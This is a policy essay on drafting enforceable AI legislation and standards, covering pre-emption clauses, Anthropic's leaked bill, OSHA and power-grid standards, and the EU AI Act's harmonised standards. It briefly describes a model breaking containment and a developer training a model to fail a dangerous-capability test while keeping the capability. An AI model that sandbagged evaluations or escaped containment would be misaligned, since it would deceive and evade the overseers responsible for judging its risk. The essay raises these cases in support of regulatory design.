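Legal knowledge matters more for phrases whose effect depends on earlier cases. The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would have pre-empted state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", meaning federal law would have overridden them for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that no existing pre-emption law uses "specifically regulating", so courts have no firm precedent for it.

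Congress has elsewhere used the wider phrase "relating to", which displaces any state law with a connection to the federal subject. It used a narrower phrase, "expressly regulates", in a law on unwanted email, and that displaces only state laws that name the subject on their face. Bullock, a lawyer at LawAI, thinks courts would read the new phrase as falling between the two and ask what a state law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), California had banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs. The Supreme Court held that federal law on slaughterhouses displaced the ban because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses.

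The draft's definition of "development" adds to the uncertainty. It includes setting training objectives, changing a model's weights, and deciding before release whether a model is ready. Some commentators thought the clause would remove only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock expects it to reach much further, to California's AB 2013 and to a Texas law against developing systems that impersonate a child while describing sexual conduct. It is unclear whether the clause covers state laws on children's chatbots. These laws bind the company that operates the chatbot, but a court could treat them as rules on development if the only practical way to comply is to retrain the model.

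An unfamiliar phrase isn't necessarily a bad one, but this clause would have lasted only three years, and a dispute over its meaning could have taken much of that time to reach the Supreme Court. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes the FRONTIER Act's clause as limited to three subjects (transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting) and lists kinds of state law that survive. States could still argue about where each subject ends, but they would know which subjects the clause covers.

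Bullock also found a duty without a clear sanction in the June draft. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could penalise a developer that failed to hire an auditor or to give the auditor timely access to records. The draft left unclear what would happen if the auditor found the developer's safeguards inadequate or missing. The agency might have tried to settle this by regulation, but Bullock warns that courts have become sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into a statute. A technical reader could easily miss this fault, because the section describes in detail what the auditor should examine.

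### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic published a set of policy proposals, the Advanced AI Framework, in June 2026. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the framework would bind only companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says in an account reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, that federal policymakers then wanted to see the ideas as a bill. Anthropic turned the framework into legislative language and shared it with a few congressional offices, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October.

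Cimino described the draft as a translation, though it was incomplete. The company's ideas for slowing AI development were so new that the company was still working out whether they could be turned into policy language.

Bullock read the bill soon after the leak. In posts that thezvi quotes, he called the drafting "okay" and the "few clear mistakes" normal for a discussion draft. He added that Claude, Anthropic's model, is "a pretty good legislative drafter", apparently assuming that the company had used it. He liked the provisions that keep auditors employed continuously and give them better access to information, though he thought the access clause conflicted with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches. He objected mainly that the bill gave the government almost no rulemaking power and only a weak power to stop a dangerous model, and that it did not provide for licensing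 auditors. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, called the bill "astonishingly bad".

Even perfect drafting would not resolve most of these complaints. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. That wording is clear, so a reader who dislikes it is objecting to the policy. Cimino defended a demanding standard as a guard against abuse of a substantial power, but accepted that it must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. The absence of licensing is equally clear. Bullock expects it to make auditors compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

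People who want less regulation also criticized the bill. David Sacks, formerly responsible for AI policy at the White House, thought its lower threshold for frontier systems could cover much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов по безопасности* (2026), a report by the Russian technology site iXBT. This would be a drafting error if Anthropic wanted to reach only the largest developers, as its framework proposed, and the bill's definitions reached further. If Anthropic meant to cover smaller companies, Sacks disagrees with the policy itself.

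Under the bill, the court would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the bill did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. This could be a drafting error or a deliberate choice. Judges normally weigh both sides before granting an injunction, but a developer could argue that Congress had excluded one side by listing only the other. Adding "and the harm likely to follow if the court makes no order" would make clear that the court must consider both.

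The dispute over pre-emption depended on the same distinction. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) explains that the draft would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety or civil rights. It would also stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would take away state courts' existing general powers to protect the public. Cimino conceded that the pre-emption wording was "not precise enough" and promised a revision. Anthropic wants to clarify that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

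The concession is convincing for general court powers, which a clause aimed at AI statutes could catch by accident, but less so for suspension. The clause Calvin quotes names state laws and decrees that "suspend the development, deployment, or internal use of an AI model", so whoever wrote it had suspension in mind. Giving that power only to the federal government may be defensible, but the draft stated that choice quite precisely.

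Cimino also explained that the risk thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, came directly from California law. Borrowing gives a drafter wording that companies already know. But California uses these figures mainly to decide what developers must publish and report, while Anthropic's draft uses them to decide when a court may stop a model. If the threshold is too high in a reporting law, officials learn less than they should, but in the draft it could leave a court unable to stop a model that was likely to kill 40 people.

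Mowshowitz objects that an incident like the Hugging Face break-in "would not trigger anything" under these thresholds. He seems to be wrong about reporting, because Cimino says the draft separately requires a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. His objection is a fairer criticism of the power to block a model.

Technical expertise doesn't guarantee careful technical definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that a policy proposal by OpenAI specifies pre-emption far more fully than measurement methods, threshold definitions or the bodies that would assess models. OpenAI knows more about measuring its models than almost anyone in Congress, so the imbalance suggests that a company's drafters, whatever their training, are most precise about the provisions the company most wants.

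### A treaty and an experiment with lay drafters

Researchers have also written legal texts that were not intended for a legislature. In November 2025 the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI with abilities so far beyond those of humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

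An inspector could not use this definition as a test. Nobody can safely run the experiment, and a government accused of building such a system could reply that its model had never shown the ability. The draft deals with this by limiting training to 10^24 operations and presuming that unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence. An inspector then has to prove how many operations were used instead of what the system could destroy. The EU AI Act uses a presumption for a similar purpose, so the researchers arrived at a sound legal technique, but it ahares the usual weakness of compute thresholds, which miss efficiently trained models.

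A text like this can look like law without working as law, and experiments by Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson help to explain why. The researchers identify centre-embedding, which means placing one clause in the middle of another, as one of the main causes of difficulty in reading legal language. In "A developer that releases a model that a person who lacks training could misuse shall publish a report," for example, the reader has to remember "a developer" until reaching "shall publish". Two shorter sentences could express the same rule.

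*Even laypeople use legalese* (2024) reports two experiments in which a total of 286 people without legal training wrote laws. In the larger one, about 200 people recruited online wrote laws against offences such as drunk driving and burglary, and also wrote stories about the same offences. Half of them had to add information after finishing a first version, to test whether legal prose becomes convoluted because drafters keep inserting conditions into existing text. In the other experiment, about 80 people wrote laws and then explained them to an imagined visitor from abroad.

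Participants used more centre-embedding in the laws than in the stories or the explanations. The researchers found no evidence that adding information later made the writing more convoluted. They favour the "magic spell hypothesis", that people use unusual language to signal a text's authority, much as strange words signal the power of a spell.

The result is a reason not to judge a draft AI rule by how much it sounds like law. An engineer who writes "shall" and "notwithstanding" may be imitating statutes without knowing what a court would need from the text. But the experiments measured sentence structure and did not test whether the participants' laws identified who owed a duty, what evidence would prove a breach or what penalty followed. The offences were also familiar, so the participants did not have to define anything as unsettled as a dangerous capability.

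*Even lawyers do not like legalese* (2023), an earlier study by the same three researchers, came closer to addressing enforceability. US lawyers understood and remembered contract terms better in plain language, and they rated the plain contracts as no less enforceable than the convoluted ones. These ratings were lawyers' opinions, and no judge ruled on the contracts. Contracts also usually bind parties who agreed to their terms, whereas a developer facing a fine of $1 million a day under a statute has a strong incentive to look for omissions in its wording.

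## Mandatory wording: what happened when engineers' standards became law

Standards committees use a fixed set of verbs to separate duties from advice. Engineers understand the convention, but US courts and regulators had to work out its legal effect when the government made voluntary workplace and power grid standards binding.

### Shall, should and may

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share one set of drafting rules, and other standards bodies follow similar ones. The examples below are invented.

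| Verb | Meaning in a standard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| shall | Requirement: anyone who departs from it does not conform | The developer shall keep its test results for 5 years |
| should | Recommendation: one course is preferred, and others remain open | The developer should use outside testers |
| may | Permission within the limits of the standard | The developer may hire a contractor to run the test |
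| can | Possibility or ability | Later training can change a model's behaviour |
| must | Constraint that comes from outside the standard | Testers must hold the licence that national law requires |

Under ISO/IEC (2004), "should" marks one option as "particularly suitable" without excluding others. *Standard language i.e., shall, should, may, and can*, guidance from IEEE, a large engineering association, reserves "must" for unavoidable situations and forbids it in requirements, although most people would take it to be stronger than "shall," "should," "may" or "can."

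A court may not respect these distinctions. Miesner and Mattiuzzo (2015), writing in a German bulletin on workplace safety standards, warn that judges could decide a company knew of optional content and should have followed it. They advise committees to check whether each requirement is necessary and to consider leaving out those that are not.

To be enforceable, a duty needs verifiable terms as well as the right verb. ISO/IEC (2021) lists verifiability among the general principles of drafting, and a requirement that an inspector can verify usually has four parts: an actor, an action, a condition and a measurable result. Take the rule "A developer shall send the state a report within 15 days after it discovers a critical safety incident." The developer is the actor, sending the report is the action, the discovery is the condition, and the report's arrival by day 15 is the result. If a drafter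 replaces "within 15 days" with "promptly", the state can no longer prove a violation by showing that the developer missed a fixed deadline.

### Guardrails and cranes

Congress wanted safety rules quickly when it created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) under a 1970 act, so for two years it let the Secretary of Labor adopt "national consensus standards" without the usual public rulemaking. These were standards that came from a recognised body and had the "substantial agreement" of the people affected. The first set appeared in May 1971, a month after the act took effect, and took much of its text from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA).

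In November 1974 Nick Laboa, an experienced repairman at a Kennecott copper smelter in Utah, hooked a plank to a tank to reach a leak more than 10 feet up. The plank had no guardrails, and he fell. OSHA's rule said that guardrails "shall be installed" on platforms above 10 feet, and an administrative law judge fined the company $350. But the ANSI document behind the rule said "should be installed" and explained that "should" meant advice.

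OSHA argued that the change of verb made no difference, because the act obliged employers to follow every standard it issued. The Tenth Circuit rejected the argument in *Usery v. Kennecott Copper Corp* (1977). Congress had relaxed the normal safeguards only for text that the industry had already examined and accepted, and the industry had accepted a recommendation. The Ninth Circuit likewise held in *Marshall v. Union Oil Co* (1980) that the change affected the validity of the same guardrail rule.

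ANSI's crane code said that owners of older cranes "should" modify them to meet its rules. OSHA first changed this to "shall". Ten weeks later it restored "should", partly to reflect the ANSI text accurately, and added a deadline. Inspectors later cited two steel companies over unguarded moving parts and exposed electrical equipment on older cranes.

In *Marshall v. Pittsburgh-Des Moines Steel Company* (1978), the Third Circuit accepted that OSHA had meant the rule to be mandatory but refused to enforce it because the ANSI committee had not meant it that way. Eight of the committee's other rules also contained an "unless" or an "except", and seven of those eight used "shall", so the judges inferred that the committee had deliberately chosen "should" for this one.

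OSHA lost both cases because it had adopted the rules through a shortcut that covered only what the engineers had agreed. Neither decision depended on fair notice, since any employer could understand a rule about guardrails above 10 feet. OSHA could have made both rules binding through ordinary rulemaking, and Congress could have done so by statute. An agency that used a similar shortcut for AI standards could demand no more than the committee's choice of verb allowed.

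The advisory rules also weakened the act's general duty clause, under which OSHA can cite an employer for a recognised hazard that no specific standard covers. The commission that hears employers' challenges ruled that OSHA could not use this clause for a hazard that a "should" rule already addressed, even though the "should" rule was unenforceable. Employers therefore had no enforceable duty to deal with some serious hazards.

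OSHA's *Revocation of Advisory and Repetitive Standards* (1984) removed 153 of 194 such provisions, including the guardrail rule, almost 13 years after the agency adopted the first set. Twelve of the 58 commenters had asked OSHA to change every "should" to "shall" through proper rulemaking. OSHA kept 41 provisions because they gave useful guidance or because a mandatory rule made no sense without them.

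Under one of the 41, as quoted by OSHRC, workers "should not be assigned" to tasks requiring a respirator unless they were physically able to do the work. OSHA admitted that it still could not enforce the provisions it kept, and planned to replace them with mandatory rules. It also amended its regulations so that when it incorporated an outside standard, only the mandatory parts became law.

### Electricity standards after 2005

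In August 2003 a blackout spread from northern Ohio across much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario. At the time, utilities followed reliability standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) voluntarily. In 2005 Congress provided for mandatory standards, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. NERC would write the standards, but each would become binding only after the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved it, and OSHA's shortcut had included no comparable review.

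FERC's criteria resemble the four parts of a verifiable requirement. A standard should make clear what it requires and of whom, what penalties a violation could bring, and how to tell whether a company has complied. NERC submitted 107 standards in 2006. In Order No. 693, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007), FERC approved 83 and held the other 24 until it had more information. It ordered significant improvements to 56 of the approved standards, so only 27 of the 107 passed without such an order.

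Power companies and grid operators objected to phrases such as "adequate", "sufficient", "where practical" and "as soon as possible". Suppose a standard requires an operator to cut demand "as soon as possible" after a line fails, and the operator takes nine minutes. An engineer reviewing the event might consider that slow but understandable, but an enforcement lawyer has to show that the operator could have done it faster.

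The Midwest's grid operator, MISO, identified two structural faults in the standards. NERC's drafters had formatted explanatory material the same way as requirements, so companies were trying to work out how to measure compliance with background text. Some standards also mentioned a type of company in their requirements but left it out of the section listing who had to comply. FERC disagreed that this made applicability unclear, because a requirement can mention a company without binding it, but told NERC to make sure the list included everyone who had to comply.

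FERC concluded that none of the 83 standards was too ambiguous to enforce. It reasoned that regulators routinely enforce general wording, and that it could consider any real ambiguity in a particular case when deciding whether to impose a penalty. It also accepted NERC's argument that binding standards could be clarified as cases arose, whereas under voluntary ones nobody could compel a company to correct its behaviour. This is a reasonable case for acting before the text is perfect, but it depends on trusting the regulator to be lenient where the wording is unclear.

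The drafting process became more formal. NERC now had to file each standard with a statement of its purpose and an account of how it was developed, and FERC could send a standard back with a deadline. NERC's format separated the requirements from the "measures" (the evidence that shows compliance) and from the severity levels for violations. Twenty-one of the original standards lacked measures or severity levels. NERC revised 20 standards within months, mainly to fill these gaps, but put them to a single vote. New York's reliability council complained that members could not examine each one properly, and FERC agreed that in future each standard should have its own vote.

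Repairing the text took much longer than approving it. In 2013 FERC counted more than 150 outstanding directives to NERC and withdrew 41 of them. In the same decision, *Retirement of Requirements in Reliability Standards* (2013), it also removed 34 requirements that were redundant or did little to protect the grid. It removed 18 more in *Electric Reliability Organization Proposal to Retire Requirements in Reliability Standards* (2020).

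### A list of words to avoid

Some standards bodies try to catch unenforceable wording before a regulator sees it. The NFPA publishes the National Electrical Code, wiring rules that many US states and cities adopt as law. According to NFPA's *National Electrical Code Style Manual* (2023), the code's committee adopted its first style manual in May 1969, so the manual predates OSHA and the mandatory electricity standards. The 2023 edition calls for mandatory requirements to be stated clearly, to encourage places that adopt the code to apply it uniformly and without changes.

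NFPA's *NEC Style Manual* (2020) lists 54 "possibly unenforceable and vague terms", among them "adequate", "appropriate", "periodically", "reasonable", "significant" and "sufficient". A committee that wants to use one must check it in context and drop it if the resulting requirement is vague or unenforceable. The manual replaces "Conduit shall be adequately supported at periodic intervals" with "Conduit shall be supported at intervals not exceeding 3 m (10 ft)", which an inspector can check with a tape measure.

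Several phrases in the FRONTIER Act would need the same check, including "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation and "substantially similar form". But the list was written for wiring rules, and it omits "material" and "meaningful", two of the words that cause the most difficulty in AI bills. The list is also not a legal test. It includes "designed for the purpose", although the Supreme Court upheld very similar words in *Hoffman Estates*.

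The manual also tells committees to use short sentences, to avoid putting several requirements in one subdivision, and to move explanations into notes that contain no requirements. It allows "may" in a rule only where an authority has discretion, for example to accept an alternative method.

### Rewriting an AI testing clause

The following clause is invented, but its style is common in safety policies:

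> Frontier models should be adequately tested for dangerous biological capabilities before release and periodically thereafter, and significant risks should be appropriately addressed.

The first step is to change "should" to "shall". This turns advice into a duty, so a committee that had agreed only to the advice would need to vote again. The second step is to split the sentence into its three duties: to test, to retest and to act on the results.

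The third step is to name who must comply. The conduit rule names nobody, which works because an inspector can examine the conduit regardless of who installed it. An AI model cannot be checked this way, so the clause should bind "a developer", defined, as in AB 2013, to include anyone who substantially modifies the model.

The drafter next revises the conditions, and can cover internal use by replacing "before release" with a reference to the first use for any purpose other than training or testing. The drafter also replaces "periodically" with a maximum interval, as in the conduit rule.

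The hardest words to replace are "adequately", "significant" and "appropriately", because they conceal decisions that the committee has not made. It has to choose a test, a result that triggers action and the action itself. Suppose it chooses the trial described earlier, in which novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with or without the model's help, and puts the details in an annex. The final step is to specify the records that would prove compliance, as NERC's measures do. The result might read:

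> (A) A developer shall complete the test in Annex 1 before anyone uses a frontier model for a purpose other than training or testing it. (B) While anyone other than its employees has access to the model, the developer shall repeat the test at intervals of no more than 6 months. (C) If the success rate of participants with the model is at least 15 percentage points higher than that of participants without it, the developer shall, within 24 hours, end access for everyone except its employees. (D) The developer shall keep the test plan and each participant's result for 5 years.

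An inspector could check compliance with all four paragraphs, but an engineer would find two problems that a drafter following the style rules could miss. A developer that has published its model's weights cannot comply with (C) after a repeat test, because it cannot recall the copies. The test may also have too few participants to support the threshold. If the true success rates are 20% and 40%, a trial with 50 people in each group will show a difference below 15 percentage points more than a quarter of the time by chance. Reducing that to about one time in 40 would require roughly 615 people in each group.

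The figure of 15 points is also invented. The style rules require the committee to state a number, but following them does not produce evidence that the number separates safe models from dangerous ones.

### Complying with the letter of a rule

A developer could satisfy all four paragraphs by training its model to fail at the task in Annex 1 while leaving its other biological abilities intact. Precise wording lets a company work out the minimum it has to do. FERC raised a related concern when it refused to specify every violation and its penalty in advance, saying that companies might treat the penalty as a cost of doing business. It wanted standards specific enough to give notice but general enough to cover "unanticipated but serious actions or omissions".

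A better answer than making all the wording vaguer is to keep the precise duties and add a general one, as US workplace law does. If every duty were vague, the regulator would struggle to prove even ordinary violations. For example, a fifth paragraph could prohibit a developer from giving outsiders access to a model that it knows, or has good reason to know, would help a novice make a biological weapon, whatever the result of the test. Requiring knowledge would give the developer some protection against surprise, much as FERC said penalties were warranted only when a company knew or reasonably should have known that it was breaking a standard.

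The drafter should spell out how the specific and general duties fit together, because OSHA's "should" rules displaced its general duty clause. Without the words "whatever the result of the test", a developer could argue that the specific test displaced the general duty in the same way. The general paragraph would still be harder to enforce than the others, because it requires proof of what the developer knew.

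### How closely wiring and power grids resemble AI

AI safety standards most resemble those of the two industries in how they were written. In both industries, specialists wrote for colleagues who shared their assumptions and could settle doubtful cases by discussion, and the law later attached penalties to their words. Many AI safety frameworks and testing guidelines began the same way. The grid is the closer parallel because its standards also bind companies that can afford engineers and lawyers, and try to prevent rare, severe failures.

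The comparison is weaker when it comes to measurement. Ten feet is the same height in every factory, and a grid operator can read voltage from an instrument. Evaluators of AI models do not yet agree on which tests indicate danger, and experts can grade the same answers very differently, as three did for Mythos 5.1. FERC planned to resolve some ambiguous terms by relying on the industry's common interpretation, but the utilities' trade association replied that it was unclear which interpretations FERC meant. AI developers have had much less time than utilities to form common interpretations.

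Drafters can already write duties for AI developers' conduct that are as precise as the conduit rule. Paragraphs (A), (B) and (D) require a developer to run a named test, repeat it on schedule and keep the results, and an inspector can verify all of this without knowing how dangerous the model is. Paragraph (C) depends on a threshold that researchers have not yet justified. Until they do, a drafter could replace that paragraph with a duty to send the result to an official who has the power to restrict the model and must give reasons for the decision.

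## Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

Since 1985 the European Union has left much of the technical detail of its product laws to standards bodies, and it checks their text more closely than OSHA did in 1971. By late 2026, one AI Act standard, EN 18286, had gained legal effect through this system. It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to make sure its AI systems meet legal requirements. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have such procedures. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk uses.

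The Commission's request to the standards bodies does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, who can follow a code of practice instead of standards. But in its 2024 policy brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre expects the standards to work for high-risk systems that contain such a model, such as a recruitment tool built on a chatbot.

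### From request to citation

The Commission made its request to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force. The original deadline was April 2025, and a second request moved it to August 2026, according to a Council of the European Union timeline. Drafting in JTC 21, the two bodies' joint committee, went slowly. The JRC brief reports that experts often struggled to agree on which new projects to start and what each should cover.

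The draft of EN 18286 went to public enquiry on 30 October 2025. According to adamleonsmith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, national standards bodies had 12 weeks to vote and comment, and 17 partner and liaison organisations could also comment. One of these was Equinet, the network of national equality bodies. A formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence*. Digital Policy Alert, a regulation tracker, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October, nearly three years and five months after the request.

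| Step | Who brings legal knowledge | What can stop the text |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Commission officials, who choose the legal requirements to cover | CEN and CENELEC can decline it |
| Drafting | Commission observers, and any lawyers among the experts | Failure to reach consensus |
| Public enquiry | Outside commenters, such as trade unions and equality bodies | A negative vote by the national bodies |
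| Formal vote | Nobody in particular | A negative vote or, in the usual procedure, a negative legal assessment |
| Citation | The Commission's AI Office | The Commission's refusal to cite |
| After citation | National governments, the European Parliament and the EU courts | A formal objection or a court ruling |

A company that bought EN 18286 in August could follow it immediately but had no presumption of conformity until October. The presumption covers only Article 17, as the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains. The standard therefore does not protect a provider with excellent procedures against a claim that its system is inaccurate.

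### Lawyers in and around JTC 21

About 200 people registered for JTC 21's November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Experts do not need a legal qualification to join, though some have one. In *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Ho-Dac identifies herself as a professor of private law and a volunteer on the French AI standards committee.

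JTC 21 gets legal advice most regularly from the European Commission. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that seven officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. Five came from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is carried out. The observers explain the Act and comment on drafts but cannot vote.

JTC 21's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert, so nobody outside the committee knows exactly whom its experts work for. In March 2025 a task group sent members a questionnaire, and the Commission says the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence about who shapes the text, because an "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients, and a person whose employer pays for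 full-time drafting can do more than several volunteers who attend once a month. The Commission's account of the questionnaire also mentions nationality, gender and interests represented, but not legal training.

Small firms and trade unions do hold some influential posts. Small Business Standards, which represents small companies, leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The EU funds such groups, giving an average of €366,000 a year to the confederation and €1.37 million to ANEC, which represents consumers. These grants must cover all their standards work, including toys and lifts as well as AI.

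### How assessors test a draft

In most fields, a harmonised standards (HAS) consultant, who works for the Commission through a contractor, is the first person outside the standards bodies to compare a draft systematically with the law. CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)* first allows the standards bodies' central office up to 15 working days to check the draft, then gives the committee four weeks to revise it and the consultant 35 days to report. One round can take 12 weeks. A committee goes through two such rounds, one before the enquiry and one before the formal vote, with a further assessment during the enquiry.

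A negative report during the enquiry causes no delay, but one issued before the formal vote suspends the vote. If the committee cannot resolve the problem, it can remove the standard's link to the legislation, temporarily or permanently, or abandon the project. A standard without this link can still be sold, but it cannot give a company a presumption of conformity.

The Commission decided not to use these consultants for the AI Act. Instead, AI Office officials assess the drafts against the consultants' checklist, with help from the Joint Research Centre. According to the Commission, a standard's requirements must be consistent with EU law and clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests must be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. The standard should not interpret legal requirements or repeat them unsuitably, and its requirements should concern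 the product rather than the company's competence or resources.

Two of these criteria are hard to apply to AI. Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". If JTC 21 required a hiring tool to be right 95% of the time, it would be interpreting "appropriate", but if it required only appropriate accuracy, it would be repeating the law. A quality management standard has to regulate the company, because Article 17 does, so an assessor who applied the product criterion literally would have to reject EN 18286. The Commission must therefore have read the checklist somewhat flexibly.

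In February 2025 about a dozen officials used the checklist to review every draft AI standard. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Engineers could have trouble spotting problems with how the standards fitted together, since each working group might write a sound text and still leave a gap between its standard and the next.

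Each harmonised standard also needs an annex that shows which clause supports which legal requirement, and the European Commission can decline to cite a standard that lacks one. In a decision on a standard for biobanks, which store biological samples, the Commission explains that it had not cited an earlier version because the annex was missing. CEN had to amend the standard before the Commission would cite it.

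The Commission says that when it relied on outside consultants, standards commonly reached it with faults that led to rejection or further revision, though it gives no rejection rate. It says its observers in JTC 21 now catch such faults earlier. The standards bodies seem to have had their own complaints about consultants, since CENELEC lets a committee challenge an assessment on grounds that include debatable readings of the law, interference in drafting, and legal or technical comments that go beyond the consultant's task. The contractor has 21 days to answer a challenge.

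Under the ban on interference, a consultant who finds "adequate testing" too vague can explain the objection at a meeting but may not help draft a replacement. This keeps consultants from judging their own work, but engineers have to guess which wording will pass and may wait another 35 days to find out. The Commission's observers can warn a working group sooner, but they also leave the drafting to the experts.

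### What the Joint Research Centre asks for

Many companies hoped to rely on international standards they already used, above all ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission examined it against Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable, mainly because of its concept of risk.

ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, good or bad, which an organisation judges against its own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Suppose a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 1% of applicants because it misreads career breaks. An employer with plenty of good candidates might reasonably decide that this does not threaten its objectives. Under the Act, the provider must consider the people the tool rejected. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess effects on individuals, but only as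 an input to managing their own risks.

The JRC brief finds the same difference across much of the international work on AI, and raises two further problems. International documents tend to focus on the organisation, while the Act needs requirements for the system itself, from its first design to its use after sale. Existing international standards also omitted many modern techniques, including generative AI, when the brief appeared in 2024. Still, according to the brief, a planned ISO/IEC classification of transparency information could serve as a foundation, and existing information-security standards are useful for the computers on which an AI system runs. Those security standards would need additions for attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data.

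A document that contains only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. But the researchers also warn against a long list of abstract requirements, which would burden companies without telling them what to do. For record-keeping, they suggest a minimum set of items that every system should log, such as times, software versions and user actions, which an inspector can look for in the log.

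Accuracy is harder because no single figure suits both a medical scanner and a hiring tool. According to the brief, a general standard cannot set every threshold, so it should give clear rules on how a provider chooses and tests its measure and threshold, and what evidence it keeps. Such a clause might read, "The provider shall set a minimum accuracy for each group identified in its risk assessment, record its reasons, and test the system against that minimum before sale."

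This is a sensible way to avoid the problem with "appropriate", and it gives an authority several things to verify. But a provider can still choose a low minimum and write persuasive reasons for it. The authority would then need its own experts to argue that the reasons were bad.

### What citation changes

A company that departs from a "shall" in EN 18286 loses the presumption of conformity and has to show in its own way that it meets Article 17. The departure does not in itself break the law, whereas an American employer that departs from an OSHA rule may be breaking it. Showing compliance without the standard is slower and less certain, so most companies have a strong reason to follow it, and the Court of Justice has treated cited standards accordingly in two judgments.

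The first, *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), concerned crushed rock that a builder had bought to lay under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. A harmonised standard covered this type of rock, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the standard, which a private body had written. In 2016 the Court held that it could, because such standards "form part of EU law" (quoted in Ho-Dac). It reasoned that the standard served to implement a directive, that the Commission had requested it and supervised the work, and that it had legal effects only once the Commission had published its reference.

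The Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish judges when they decided whether the supplier had broken its contract with the builder. A company that follows an AI standard could similarly lose a contract case against a customer.

The judgment gives judges the last word on what JTC 21's text means. If the experts share an understanding of a term but never write it down, a court may read the term differently, much as an American court refused to treat a roof as a floor in *Diamond Roofing*. The Court also stressed the European Commission's duty of "detailed monitoring", which made the Commission more careful. The Commission says it then wrote guidance for the officials who check standards, and moved its citations of standards from the Official Journal's series for notices to the series for legislation.

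The second judgment, *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), concerned public access to harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC own the copyright in their standards, which national bodies sell, and the Official Journal prints only the title and number. Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on toys. The Commission refused, to protect the owners' commercial interests. Euronews (2024) reported that the Court of Justice overturned the refusal, and an earlier ruling that had upheld it, because of an "overriding public interest" in disclosure. The Court had already decided that these standards were part of EU law, and people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

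The Commission accepts that it must now disclose cited standards on request, but argues that this duty does not extend to drafts and minutes, because they have no legal effect. That distinction follows from the Court's reasoning, but it may leave the lawyers on either side of a case without access to the minutes that explain why the committee chose a word. A European judge could still compare clauses, as judges did in the American crane case when they worked out what "should" meant by studying how the engineers had worded their other rules.

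### Questions of rights in a technical committee

The AI Act requires more of engineers than earlier product laws did. Ho-Dac points out that it is the first law in the EU's product framework to protect fundamental rights alongside health and safety. She argues that the standards should reflect those rights, so the people who write them need some expertise in fundamental rights. Others think the EU's political institutions should make decisions about rights, and that standards should not.

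The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in 2023 that the Act's broad wording would leave technical committees with questions about rights that they were not equipped to settle. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* supports the claim that the committees would face such questions. It describes the standards bodies as having to make "broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk systems, as well as technical ones.

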